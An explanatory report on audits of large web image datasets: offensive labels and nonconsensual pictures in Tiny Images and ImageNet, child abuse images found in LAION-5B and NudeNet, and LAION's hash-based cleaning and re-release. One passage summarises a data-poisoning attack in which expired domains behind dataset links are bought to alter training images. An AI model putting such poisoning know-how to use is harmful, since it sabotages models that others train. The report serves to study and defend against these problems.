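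The list is best read as a minimum, because requiring five people to agree excludes doubtful cases and averaging scores by category can hide a single offending picture in an otherwise innocent category. For example, one image on the list came from the category "holster", whose average nudity score was only 0.06 out of 1.

The volunteers could judge what a picture showed, but they could not ask the person in it about consent. There is little doubt that a picture taken up a stranger's skirt was taken without consent. Consent is less clear in nude pictures, and one picture on the list was by the Japanese art photographer Nobuyoshi Araki. Prabhu and Birhane acknowledge that context matters in such cases, and note that possessing that photograph could be illegal in some countries.

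They also found infants and children in at least 30 categories, including predictable ones such as "crib" and "diaper", but also "screwdriver" and "computer keyboard". Sorting the categories of people, as Yang and colleagues had done, would not have found these children or the women in the bikini pictures.

The auditors' census used models that guess a person's gender from a photograph, a task they themselves called "scientifically flawed" and open to abuse. They acknowledged the "moral paradox" of using such models to criticise a dataset. Their results support the objection. When they compared the two sets of models category by category, the counts of people had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but the correlation was only 0.72 for their measure of gender and 0.57 for age.

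The census's finding that men outnumbered women by nearly three to one is therefore a rough indication at best, as are its comparisons of who appears with which dog breeds and musical instruments. The list of 61 pictures is more reliable because, although the gender scores helped to pick out the categories for inspection, people made the final decision about each picture.

### Was Tiny Images too large to repair?

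MIT took Tiny Images offline after The Register asked about the auditors' findings. Lero, the Irish research centre where Birhane worked, called the withdrawal a direct result of the research.

The owners of Tiny Images apparently planned at first to repair the dataset. Torralba said they should have screened the images by hand and had taken the dataset offline "so that the offending images and categories can be removed", as Dan Robitzki reported for Futurism. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman then published a letter making the withdrawal permanent. They argued that there were too many images to check, that the images were so small that people might not recognise what they showed, and that inspection by hand could not guarantee the removal of every offensive one.

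The point about small images is hard to reconcile with the owners' own research. In their tests, people were only 7% worse at recognizing scenes at 32 by 32 pixels than at full resolution, and four volunteers looking for cars in tiny pictures outperformed the best software using full-sized ones. The owners had also stored a link to each original, so a reviewer could have checked at least some doubtful cases against the originals, although many links had probably stopped working by 2020.

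The argument is stronger for details, because the same research found that people recognised small objects mostly from their surroundings and could not identify them when they were cut out of the scene. A reviewer could probably see that a tiny picture showed a woman on a beach, but might not be able to tell whether she knew she was being photographed.

The number of images made checking by hand difficult but not impossible. If one person could sort 50 images a minute, the rate Crawford and Paglen report for ImageNet's workers, a single pass through 79.3 million would take about 26,400 hours, or 13 years of full-time work. A paid crowd could do that in months. It would still make mistakes, as ImageNet's workers did when they let through the pictures that Prabhu and Birhane later found. The letter was right that checking by hand offers no guarantee, but requiring one would prevent anyone from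 publishing a large collection of images from the web.

Checking the words would have been far easier. At ten nouns a minute, one person could read the whole list in about three weeks, and deleting a category takes almost no time. Prabhu and Birhane had recommended something close to this. They wanted the owners to remove the offensive categories, as ImageNet's makers had planned to do, and did not call for withdrawing the whole dataset.

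Deleting the offensive words would not have been enough. The owners had not removed duplicates filed under different nouns, so a picture deleted from under a slur could still be in the dataset under another word. Harmless nouns could also have brought in pornographic pictures, as they had in ImageNet. About 23% of the images, some 18 million, showed people, and nobody had reviewed them. The owners had good reason to doubt that a quick repair would work, but they were less justified in presenting perfect inspection and permanent withdrawal as the only options.

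### What each response kept and lost

Permanent withdrawal also removes evidence. Crawford and Paglen warned about this in 2019, when several face datasets disappeared. Developers had already built systems with downloaded copies, and without the originals, outsiders could no longer trace a system's assumptions to their source. After Tiny Images was retracted, researchers who deleted their copies as requested could not check the audit against the pictures. They could still consult a table Prabhu and Birhane had published, which lists 75,846 nouns and the number of images under each but not what the images showed. The table is useful because even the owners' figures varied, and Torralba told reporters in 2020 that the dataset had 53,464 nouns.

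ImageNet's makers preserved more of the record. Yang and colleagues published the rejected categories as WordNet reference numbers, so other researchers could look up each word and question the decision without the paper printing hundreds of slurs. When Crawford and Paglen wrote their essay, people could still download the web addresses of the missing pictures, which helped researchers but also let anyone reassemble the insulting categories.

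The repair also kept test results comparable, because it did not change the 1,000-category version. Researchers judge a new system partly by running it on the same pictures as older ones. ImageNet's makers altered that version only later, when they blurred faces. Researchers who stopped using Tiny Images could no longer repeat earlier experiments on it. However, the unchanged 1,000-category version of ImageNet still contained the pictures that Prabhu and Birhane later found there.

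Retracting Tiny Images did more for the people pictured than repairing ImageNet did, because MIT stopped distributing every photograph, whatever its label. The ImageNet repair removed offensive labels, but people labeled "gymnast", for example, stayed in the dataset even though nobody had asked for their consent either. Prabhu and Birhane suggested replacing pictures taken without consent with new ones of people who had agreed and been paid. They also cautioned that only wealthy institutions might be able to afford such datasets, and that most of the people who agreed to pose might be poor.

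The auditors faced a similar conflict over their own evidence. They had used a face-search website to identify women in ImageNet's pictures by name, including teachers and medical professionals. They alerted the curators but published no details, for fear of drawing attention to the women. They did publish the file names of the 61 pictures, which lets owners of other copies of the dataset delete them but also helps anyone with a copy find them.

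Crawford and Paglen wanted future researchers to have access to withdrawn datasets without repeating the harm, but did not specify how. One option is a closed archive that auditors could apply to use. It would preserve the evidence, but it would also keep photographs that some of their subjects would rather have deleted.

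## How child abuse images were found in LAION-5B

In September 2021 LAION released LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B with about 414 million links to captioned images. Unlike Tiny Images, it had no list of categories that auditors could read. For *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) instead typed everyday words into the search tool that LAION had published with the dataset. Harmless words about women returned pornography, including pictures of rape.

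The search tool may have contributed to the bad results, because it ranked images using CLIP, which has its own biases. The auditors therefore checked the captions directly. For each of three harmless words, they took every entry whose caption contained the word and counted those that also had a sexual term in the caption or web address. The shares were 16%, 28% and 34%. LAION had estimated that under 1% of the dataset's images were unsafe. Both figures could be right, because the auditors had picked words that gave bad results in the search tool.

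The check also cast doubt on LAION's safety flag. Of the 25,201 entries with a sexual term, the flag marked only 1,355, about 5%, as unsafe. Some of the others may have been safe, since some of the terms have innocent uses and some harmless pictures had obscene captions.

Birhane and colleagues also tested the caption filter on a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins. LAION-400M kept only pairs with a CLIP score of at least 0.3. A caption describing a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag scored 0.28, so the filter would have discarded it. A caption describing a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31 and would have passed. The auditors had made up both captions, so the test shows that the filter could keep an insulting caption and reject an accurate one, but not how often it did.

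The auditors warned that datasets gathered this way also contain illegal images, including images of sexual abuse, and that a model might memorise one and reproduce it. They could not say how many there were, because they did not compare the images with any database of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

The auditors reported nausea and headaches from looking through the results, and they worked away from their offices so that colleagues would not see the pictures. Meanwhile, LAION was telling donors that every $5,000 would add at least a billion more image-text pairs. Birhane and colleagues still asked LAION to keep the dataset open to researchers, under a stricter licence. They argued that companies' private datasets probably had the same problems and that outsiders could not examine those at all.

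### Warnings that nobody could confirm

LAION's engineers knew about the risk. When a researcher asked in LAION's public chat in 2021 how the organisation handled illegal content, its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, replied that distributing a link to an abuse image might itself be illegal. He added that LAION had tried to remove such links, but "there's no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023).

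LAION-5B came out the following year. In August 2022 someone reported one of its entries to Hugging Face, the platform that distributed the list, because it seemed to relate to paedophilia. One of the dataset's engineers answered in March 2023. The link was dead, but LAION had removed the entry anyway because of its caption. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reported that developers in online forums had been pointing out suspicious images since April 2023.

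Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, then found another entry whose caption appeared to describe child exploitation, and complained publicly about how long the 2022 report had been pending. Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, replied that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM in the dataset and had found none. She also objected to the attacks on colleagues.

Neither of them could settle the matter, because a caption does not prove what a picture shows, and the people arguing about it were not allowed to look for the pictures. Champandard took his concerns to David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online services. Thiel began work in September 2023. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that all the evidence until then had been anecdotal. His team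 checked a first sample of links and got no matches.

### Counting images without looking at them

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several methods. In each, either software processed the image without showing it to anyone at Stanford, or the researchers sent its URL to an organisation legally permitted to view it.

The main tool was PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's perceptual hash with the hashes of known abuse images. Child protection organisations supply the known hashes after examining the original pictures. Thiel's team sent PhotoDNA web addresses from LAION-5B, and the service fetched each picture, computed its hash and reported whether it matched, so the team never downloaded the pictures. The team already had access to the service because it routinely screened social media posts collected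 for other research.

PhotoDNA accepted about five requests a second by default. At that speed, checking all 5.85 billion links would have taken 37 years, so Thiel began with links that LAION's own detector had marked as likely to be sexually explicit.

The team then sent the matching addresses to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose staff are allowed to view and classify such images. The staff could reject a false match or report that they could not judge a person's age. This check also kept false matches out of the next stage, a search for similar pictures. Thiel explained that if PhotoDNA had wrongly matched a picture of a toaster, that search would have turned up more toasters.

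The next stage used CLIP embeddings. Starting from a confirmed image, the software retrieved the entries with the closest embeddings, and the team ran these candidates through PhotoDNA. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the figures for one part of the dataset. The first pass produced 27 matches. Searching for entries close to those matches produced 2,773 candidates, of which 1,954 were still online, and 88 of those matched. The second pass found more than three times as many matches as the first, which suggests that LAION's detector had missed many of them.

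PhotoDNA recognises only catalogued images. For pictures it did not match, the team used a classifier from Thorn, a nonprofit that makes tools for detecting child abuse images. The classifier uses a picture's content to estimate how likely it is to be CSAM, so it can flag images that nobody has reported before. The team ran it in a temporary cloud environment and sent the addresses of the highest-scoring pictures to the Canadian Centre.

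Finally, LAION's table included a cryptographic hash for each image. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives reports of CSAM, gave the team access to cryptographic hashes of known CSAM. The team could compare the two lists without having the images themselves.

| Method | Needs a working link? | What it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
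| PhotoDNA | Yes | Known images, even after small edits | Misses anything not in its database |
| Nearest neighbours | Only to check the candidates | Images that resemble confirmed ones | Resemblance is not proof |
| Thorn's classifier | Yes | Images nobody has catalogued | Gives a probability, so people must check |
| Cryptographic hashes | No | Exact copies of known images | One changed bit hides a copy |

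The cryptographic comparison also avoided the problem of links that now return a different picture, because the hashes in LAION's table were computed from the files that its software had processed earlier. PhotoDNA, by contrast, tested what the links returned in late 2023.

### How the images got past LAION

Abuse images circulate on ordinary websites as well as hidden ones, and Common Crawl's archive goes back years. Thiel pointed out to Hendrix that large platforms usually check a picture when somebody uploads it. A platform may still host pictures that were uploaded before it introduced the check or before they entered the hash databases.

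LAION had tried to catch child abuse images by using CLIP to compare each picture with written descriptions of unwanted content. Thiel thought that this had removed some illegal images but that the descriptions were poorly chosen. Some relied on legal concepts that a model does not learn from pictures. Thiel told Jones (2023), in *A widely used AI image training database contained explicit pictures of children*, that the builders were enthusiasts without much experience of safety measures. LAION told 404 Media that its filters were "rigorous".

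Thiel also told Hendrix that, with help from a child safety organisation, LAION could have filtered out "100% of all known samples" while building the dataset. That is probably too strong, because hash databases grow, so some images known in late 2023 would not have been in them when LAION built the list, and perceptual hashing can miss a heavily edited copy. Thiel later told Bloomberg that there are "always some errors" in this kind of filtering, in an article carried by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). But his main criticism doesn't depend on perfect filtering, since hash matching was an established method and LAION had not used it to screen the dataset.

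### What the count includes

Thiel's report, published on 20 December 2023, listed 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008. Each entry is a row in LAION's table, and several rows can contain the same image. The search that produced 88 extra matches, for example, found only 43 distinct images, some of them up to eight times.

Some of the other 2,218 entries may also have been child abuse images. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the Canadian Centre confirmed matches "where possible". It presumably could not confirm pictures that had already gone offline.

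The count also doesn't measure how common such images were. The team never sent most of the links to PhotoDNA and looked first where it expected to find the most such images, so dividing 3,226 by 5.85 billion, which gives about one in 1.8 million, is not a reliable estimate.

Thiel called the result a "significant undercount" and gave four reasons, which IT World Canada quotes: hash databases are incomplete, images had disappeared from the web, LAION had no original images to share, and the detector that helped choose which links to check was not very accurate.

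The disappearance of images is the only factor that is easy to quantify. About 30% of the links that Thiel's team checked were dead. If the dead links had contained abuse images at the same rate as the live ones, the full number would have been about 1.4 times the number found (1 ÷ 0.7). Thiel expected the real loss to be greater, because websites have more reason to delete abuse images than other pictures. His "gut feeling" was that the total might be two to five times what he had found, but his team had no way to test this in the study.

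The report's best-known claim is that having a copy of LAION-5B, even one downloaded in late 2023, implied possessing "thousands of illegal images". The 1,008 validated entries alone do not establish this, so the claim also relies on the suspected entries or the expected undercount. It is plausible for someone who downloaded everything, but it would not apply to someone who downloaded a small or carefully filtered part.

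Outsiders cannot check Thiel's count as they could check the audit of Tiny Images, because a published list of his findings would have shown people where to find abuse images. Readers therefore depend on the Canadian Centre's confirmation and on LAION's own count, which it made before putting a cleaned version of the dataset back online. LAION complained that Stanford had not contacted it before publishing.

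### Why people have to check the matches

In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web before using them to train its models, and sent NCMEC more than a million reports of suspected CSAM. According to The Star, NCMEC could not act on them because Amazon did not say where the material came from.

The reports also misled the public, because Amazon had filed them under a heading for generative AI and many people took them as evidence of a large number of AI-made abuse images. Amazon then told Bloomberg that none of the material it had reported was AI-generated. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn later criticised both organisations for the confusion.

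Amazon had deliberately used loose matching. When its staff reviewed the 1,098,047 items, they confirmed only 4,376, and Amazon withdrew the other reports, 99.6% of the total. Loose matching makes sense for cleaning a dataset, because losing a million harmless pictures out of billions makes little difference to a developer, but it is much less suitable for counting abuse images or reporting them to investigators.

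There is no sign that Thiel's matches were nearly as unreliable. Thiel told Hendrix that false matches were possible but unlikely, and the Canadian Centre's review was meant to catch them. Still, the validated figure of 1,008 is safer to quote.

LAION's open list also included a web address for every entry, which Amazon's early reports did not. Stanford passed the addresses to NCMEC and the Canadian Centre so they could get the pictures removed from the websites hosting them. Amazon later gave NCMEC the addresses of its confirmed images too.

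Other companies check their data in private. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that their scans had found possible CSAM, which they reported. Anthropic said it scanned its training data but had not reported any such material from it. Meta said it also scanned its data but did not comment on whether it had found any. Thiel suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, but he could examine LAION-5B only because its makers had published it.

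### What Thiel claimed about the models

Stanford said in its announcement that image generators were "trained directly" on abuse images. But in a passage of his report quoted by 404 Media, Thiel wrote that the presence of CSAM did not necessarily influence a model's output drastically. A model that has learned about children and about sexual activity from separate pictures may be able to combine the two. Thiel thought the abuse images "likely" had some influence of their own, and worried most about repeated images, which could make a model's output resemble a particular victim.

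Thiel did not measure how much the abuse images affected models trained on the dataset. That would have required comparing models trained with and without the images, and he examined the dataset rather than training models. He also did not have the copies that developers had downloaded.

Stability AI responded that it had trained its Stable Diffusion models on a filtered part of LAION-5B, and that another company, Runway, had released version 1.5. Thiel told Hendrix that the earliest models had used a broad selection of the dataset, including the sexually explicit material, where he had found most of the abuse images. If he is right, those models were very probably trained on some of these images, though nobody knows which ones or how they affected the models.

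The people in the pictures are harmed whatever the answer is. Dan Sexton is chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that gets abuse images removed from the web. He told 404 Media that keeping a victim's images out of any collection matters greatly to that person. Lloyd Richardson, the Canadian Centre's director of technology, warned that offenders could use an image generator to make new pictures of someone whose abuse had ended years before.

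### Abuse images in a dataset for detecting nudity

In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found the same problem in NudeNet, a much smaller dataset. NudeNet contains more than 700,000 images from the web, and developers used it to train software that detects nudity, for instance to help moderators. Through image matching and manual review, the Centre found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful material showing minors (*Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*). More than 120 of them showed identified or known victims.

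That is about one image in a thousand. The rate is far higher than any Thiel reported, but NudeNet's makers had deliberately collected sexual images, so the comparison is weak evidence about the web as a whole. Unlike Thiel, the Canadian Centre's staff could legally view the images. They could also examine pictures that had disappeared from their original websites, because NudeNet contained image files rather than links. The Centre's figure is probably still too low, because it searched only for abuse images it had already catalogued.

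An academic file-sharing site had offered the NudeNet dataset since June 2019 and removed the images after the Canadian Centre sent it a notice. By then, more than 250 academic works had cited NudeNet, used its images, or used a classifier trained on them. The Canadian Centre looked at 50 of these works and found that 13 had used the images and 29 the classifier.

Researchers who used the images had probably stored illegal files on their computers without knowing it. Those who used only the classifier did not need to have the images, although the classifier had been trained on them. LAION-5B users who had the table but had not run the download script had only links. According to 404 Media, it is unclear how US law treats a link to an abuse image.

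### The risk to auditors

The Canadian Centre examined NudeNet because of a tip from Mark Russo, an independent developer. Russo was building an app to detect nudity in pictures on a person's own device. He wanted to test it on NudeNet, which he believed contained only adults. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reported in December 2025 that Google suspended his account after he unpacked the dataset into his Google Drive.

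On 31 July Russo lost 14 years of email and the Google services he used to run and earn money from his apps. He appealed the same day, explaining where the images came from, but Google rejected that appeal and a second one. He also reported the dataset to NCMEC and the Canadian Centre, which led to its removal. 404 Media found that he was still locked out months later. Google restored the account only after 404 Media's reporter contacted the company, and acknowledged that it should have recognised the upload as "non-malicious" in its review.

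Google's scan correctly detected illegal images that researchers had been downloading for six years, but the company's reviewers then failed to distinguish a person storing a well-known research dataset from an offender. The consequences could have gone beyond a lost account. Google says that it reports CSAM to NCMEC or another authority, that a report may identify the user, and that NCMEC forwards reports to law enforcement.

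404 Media knew of no other case like Russo's, so it is little evidence of how often this happens. But it gives other developers a reason to delete a suspicious dataset quietly. It also shows that an auditor can get into trouble before knowing there is anything to report.

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, describes the US federal offence as "knowing possession". 404 Media's 2023 article stated that possessing or viewing such material is a federal crime "even if accidentally", which goes too far for possession. A researcher who doesn't know that a dataset contains CSAM is therefore in a different position from one who finds it and keeps the files for further study. Auditors normally save the evidence and show it to a colleague, but doing so with CSAM is risky.

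Some organisations have arranged exceptions. Canadian law allows certain research, so US academics send work to colleagues there. British prosecutors have agreed that the Internet Watch Foundation may download and hold abuse images for its work. At Purdue University, two forensic researchers have law enforcement status and do this work in a secure police facility with cameras and a separate network. These arrangements suit specialists who know in advance what they will be handling, but they don't help a developer like Russo.

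In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Mithani (2025) reports that US law gives no federal protection to people who test whether a model can produce CSAM. Even Thorn, a specialist organisation, avoids some research because it cannot tell which parts are legally risky, according to one of its engineers.

The U.S. Senate's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025), a bill introduced in July 2025, would reduce the legal risk for some people who screen datasets. A federal standards agency would write a voluntary guide to finding, removing and reporting CSAM in training data gathered automatically from the web. Courts would have to dismiss claims against AI developers and data collectors for work that followed the guide, unless the developer or collector had acted recklessly, with gross negligence or worse. LegiList's *PROACTIV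 Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* records no action on the bill after its referral to a committee on the day it was introduced.

The bill defines developers as people who make AI systems commercially available, and data collectors as people who specialise in preparing training data. Academic auditors such as Birhane and Thiel would probably fit neither definition. Russo might count as a developer, but protection from lawsuits would not have stopped Google from closing his account.

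## How LAION took down, cleaned and re-released its dataset

LAION took LAION-5B and LAION-400M offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published Thiel's report. In one announcement that day, LAION referred to "regular maintenance procedures" and promised that the datasets would return in the second half of January. The announcement did not mention Stanford, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). In another statement dated the same day, LAION (2023) acknowledged the press reports about Stanford's findings and said it was taking the datasets down temporarily to make sure they were safe.

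In a longer account eight months later, LAION (2024) said it had also urged everyone using LAION-5B to delete it or remove the suspected links. This request makes the takedown a retraction, although LAION meant from the start to bring the dataset back. Users could delete their copies but had no practical way to remove only the suspected links, because nobody had given them a list.

After a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION said at the end of its December statement that the abuse material "must be deleted immediately" under Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 17 gives people a right to have their personal data erased, for instance when someone has processed it unlawfully. LAION did not say who had started the discussion or whether the commissioner had ordered anything.

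The same duty would presumably apply to users in the EU who had downloaded the images, but anyone who did not know which images were illegal could comply only by deleting all of them. LAION says it deleted data wherever it suspected links to illegal images, but it must have kept a copy of the original list, because it made the new version from that list.

### Should Stanford have told LAION first?

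LAION complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg, a day before publication. It compared the case to computer security, where a person who finds a flaw normally tells the owner privately so the owner can fix it before others exploit it. Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months while LAION and Hugging Face kept distributing the links.

Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not contacted LAION, and said the study was not meant as "some kind of gotcha". His team's reports to child protection organisations covered the websites hosting the images but not the dataset.

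LAION had been slow to respond to earlier warnings. Its engineers took seven months to answer the user report of August 2022, and Thiel told Hendrix that the person who brought him the problem had been unable to get any action. Earlier in 2023, LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, had told Bloomberg that he knew of no CSAM in LAION-5B but that he had not reviewed the data "in great depth", according to The Register.

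This history might have made Stanford doubt that a private warning would help, though Thiel did not give it as his reason. LAION's reaction suggests that a warning would have helped, since LAION took the dataset down on the day it says it heard about the report. Stanford could have told LAION once the Canadian Centre had confirmed the first matches, and the takedown would probably have come weeks earlier. But LAION would not have had time to finish repairing the dataset before the report came out unless Stanford had delayed the report for most of a year.

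### Matching without opening a link

LAION had to find the abuse images without looking at them, so it compared cryptographic hashes, one of the methods Thiel had used. It could do this because of a precaution it had taken against a different danger.

In early 2023, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that the addresses in a link-list dataset stay the same while the images behind them can change. When a domain name expires, whoever buys it controls what its old addresses return. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, enough to sabotage a model by some known methods. They advised dataset owners to publish a cryptographic hash of every image so that users could reject any file that had changed.

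LAION computed such hashes for LAION-5B in March 2023. A year later it compared them with hashes of known and suspected abuse images and published a dated log of the results.

| Date in 2024 | Who supplied the hashes | Hashes | Matching links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February | Internet Watch Foundation | 1.5 million | 11 |
| 20 March | Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| 26 March | Internet Watch Foundation, a wider selection | 2.2 million | 18, including the first 11 |
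| 24 April | Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

One of the 18 British matches came from a hash of a web address rather than of an image. The three suppliers' lists produced final totals of 1,129, 18 and 1,714 matches, or 2,861 in all. Some links matched more than one list, so there were 2,236 distinct links. According to LAION, these included all 1,008 links that outside organisations had validated for Thiel.

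LAION says its lists were current to July 2024, but the log shows no new hashes after April. LAION's Hugging Face page dates the files of one of the two new versions to 5 June. LAION did not report the results of any further check in July.

### Removing links without pointing to them

LAION could not simply delete the 2,236 links and publish what was left, because many people had copies of LAION-5B. Anyone with a copy could have compared it with the new list and found the links to illegal abuse images.

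Thiel ran into this problem during his own study. He told Hendrix that he had first thought that finding and removing the images would be enough. But the datasets were stored in a system that records every change, so the record of the removals would have listed the images' addresses. He concluded that the datasets needed a much larger change, such as leaving out all explicit pictures, all pictures of children, or the work of artists who had opted out. He told 404 Media that the LAION datasets "kind of just need to be scratched", although he allowed that researchers might have a case for keeping copies.

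LAION responded by removing tens of millions of other entries at the same time. It first removed the 2,236 links, along with links to children's photographs that Human Rights Watch had reported. Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the links it reported were removed. LAION's own detector had estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely each picture was to be unsafe. LAION then removed every entry that scored above 0.95 and whose text also triggered a filter for keywords that child protection organisations had recommended.

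By LAION's account, this removed about 65 million entries. Someone who compares the old list with the new one therefore gets 65 million links, of which one in about 29,000 matched a hash of suspected abuse material:

$$\frac{65{,}000{,}000}{2{,}236}\approx 29{,}000$$

LAION released the cleaned dataset on 30 August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B-research. A stricter version, Re-LAION-5B-research-safe, leaves out most sexual content by lowering the cut-off to 0.45. LAION puts its removals at 176 million, or about 79,000 for every matched link.

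LAION could not remove the links from old copies of LAION-5B, but its method avoided marking them. The method also lets people clean the copies they already have. They can compare their list with Re-LAION and delete every picture whose entry is missing, without learning which of the deleted pictures were illegal or downloading billions of images again. Owners of derivative datasets can do the same.

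Users must now state their affiliation and agree to research use before downloading either version. LAION strongly advises against using the datasets in industry, but released them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

### Is 2,236 an upper bound?

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound", but one version of this claim covers only links to material known to the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*, LAION's scientific lead, Jenia Jitsev, was similarly careful, describing the new dataset as cleaned of links known to those partners. Elsewhere in its account, LAION drops this condition and says that the original dataset contained one or two thousand links to suspected CSAM "and not larger", and that this refutes claims of many thousands.

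The count of 2,236 may be too high. The lists included suspected as well as confirmed abuse images, so some matches may be legal pictures. Nobody at LAION opened the links, and many no longer work. LAION estimated that 1,228 were dead by subtracting Thiel's 1,008 validated entries from 2,236, but this assumes that Thiel found every live link. He could not have, because his team examined only about 32 million entries, according to The Register, out of 5.85 billion.

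Dead links also matter less than LAION implies, because a developer who followed a working link in 2022 could download the image then, even if the link is now dead.

There are stronger reasons to think the number is too low. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, so LAION missed any abuse image that had been resized or saved again. Carlini and colleagues lost some good pictures for the same reason. The hashes also covered only material that the suppliers already knew or suspected to be abusive.

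By LAION's figures, the 16.2 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre matched at most 1,147 links (1,129 + 18). So at least 1,089 of the 2,236 links came only from Thiel's list of 3,114 hashes. Some of those may have been false matches, but his team had also searched with perceptual hashes and a classifier. Exact matching against the two large lists alone would have missed nearly half of what LAION removed. Thiel's list missed 522 links that the other lists matched. Since each search found hundreds of links that the other missed, there are probably more that both missed.

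The number of matches also depended on which list was used. The Canadian list was about six times as long as the British one but produced 63 times as many matches, so another organisation's list might have added hundreds of links or almost none.

Thiel's report listed 3,226 suspected entries, so at least 990 of them were not among LAION's 2,236. LAION compares its result only with the 1,008 validated entries and does not discuss the others. Some of the unmatched entries may have been harmless, and others may have led to files that changed slightly between March 2023, when LAION computed its hashes, and the autumn, when Thiel's team checked the links. Many were probably among the 65 million removals anyway, because Thiel had looked mainly at pictures with high scores.

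The figure of 2,236 is therefore a count of exact matches with particular lists. It makes extremely large estimates less likely but does not rule out Thiel's guess that the true number was two to five times what he had found. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated abuse images, says that complete removal is hard to guarantee because detection is imperfect, the datasets are huge and reviewing the images can harm the reviewers.

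LAION concluded that filters like those it had used for LAION-5B could not guarantee protection. It advised other dataset builders to obtain hash lists from expert organisations. That is good advice, but LAION's results suggest that builders also need perceptual hashes.

### The missing 260 million entries

Removing 65 million entries from 5.85 billion should leave about 5.79 billion, but LAION gives Re-LAION's total as 5,526,641,167. That total is for the less strict version, whose three parts LAION lists on Hugging Face at 2.16, 2.13 and 1.23 billion rows. LAION's page for the stricter version lists 2.1, 2.06 and 1.19 billion.

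| Version | Stated removals | Size this implies | Actual size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-LAION-5B-research | 65 million | 5.79 billion | 5.53 billion |
| Re-LAION-5B-research-safe | 176 million | 5.67 billion | 5.35 billion |

About 260 million entries are unaccounted for in the first version and about 320 million in the second. Rounding explains very little of this. LAION seems to have calculated its removal figures as percentages of round numbers rather than counting the entries removed. For example, it reports removing 22.42 million English entries, which is exactly 1.121% of 2 billion, but the English part of LAION-5B had 2.32 billion entries. Using the correct total would raise the figure by only about 4 million, while the English part shrank by about 160 million.

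LAION does not explain the difference. It may have dropped entries whose links were already dead when it computed the hashes in 2023, since it could not have checked those pictures. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at LAION, describe their copy of Re-LAION in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* as the older dataset with fewer samples "due to link rot". This refers to the 1.4 billion pairs they could download after about 30% of the links had failed, so it does not establish why the published list is shorter.

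LAION may also have removed duplicates. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence* (2025), which presents a dataset made from part of Re-LAION, cites an estimate that LAION-5B had 700 million duplicate images. But LAION does not mention removing any, and a thorough effort would have removed more than 260 million.

The gap makes the illegal links harder to find. Comparing the old and new lists would turn up about 323 million missing entries rather than 65 million, so only about one in 145,000 would be an illegal link. But users who clean an old copy this way would delete about five times as many entries as LAION's account suggests. Auditors also can't easily find out why a particular entry is missing, because giving a reason for every missing entry would identify the illegal links.

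### Who uses the cleaned dataset

When LAION released Re-LAION, Thiel praised it for significant improvements, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. He said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images. His praise was largely consistent with his earlier position. He had asked for more than the removal of a few thousand web addresses, and LAION had made one of the changes he suggested by removing most of the sexual content from the stricter version. Neither version excluded all pictures of children.

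Hugging Face has replaced a copy of the original dataset with a notice, *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, which explains that the dataset has legal problems and links to Re-LAION. Some researchers use Re-LAION because they cannot get the original. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared the output of image generators with 10,000 ordinary captioned pictures from the stricter version of Re-LAION.

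Cleaning does not seem to have made the dataset much less useful for research. Nezhurina and colleagues trained models of various sizes on Re-LAION and found that it was better than OpenAI's private dataset for learning to match pictures with captions, but worse for learning to name objects. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern with the original dataset.

Aubin, Quintana and colleagues used Re-LAION to filter MONET, a dataset of 103.8 million captioned images for training image generators (*MONET*, 2026). They started with 2.9 billion image-text pairs, 2.1 billion of them from the English part of LAION-5B. After discarding small and unattractive pictures, merging the rest with other collections and removing some duplicates, they had 121.1 million. They then removed the 1.29 million LAION images that were not listed in the stricter version of Re-LAION.

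This was essentially the comparison LAION had recommended for old copies. It would have removed nothing if the MONET team had started from the stricter version, so the team evidently still had the older list in some form more than two years after LAION withdrew it. Aubin and colleagues describe the 1.29 million images as "flagged" during LAION's safety revision. Many probably were, but others may have been among the entries that disappeared from Re-LAION without explanation.

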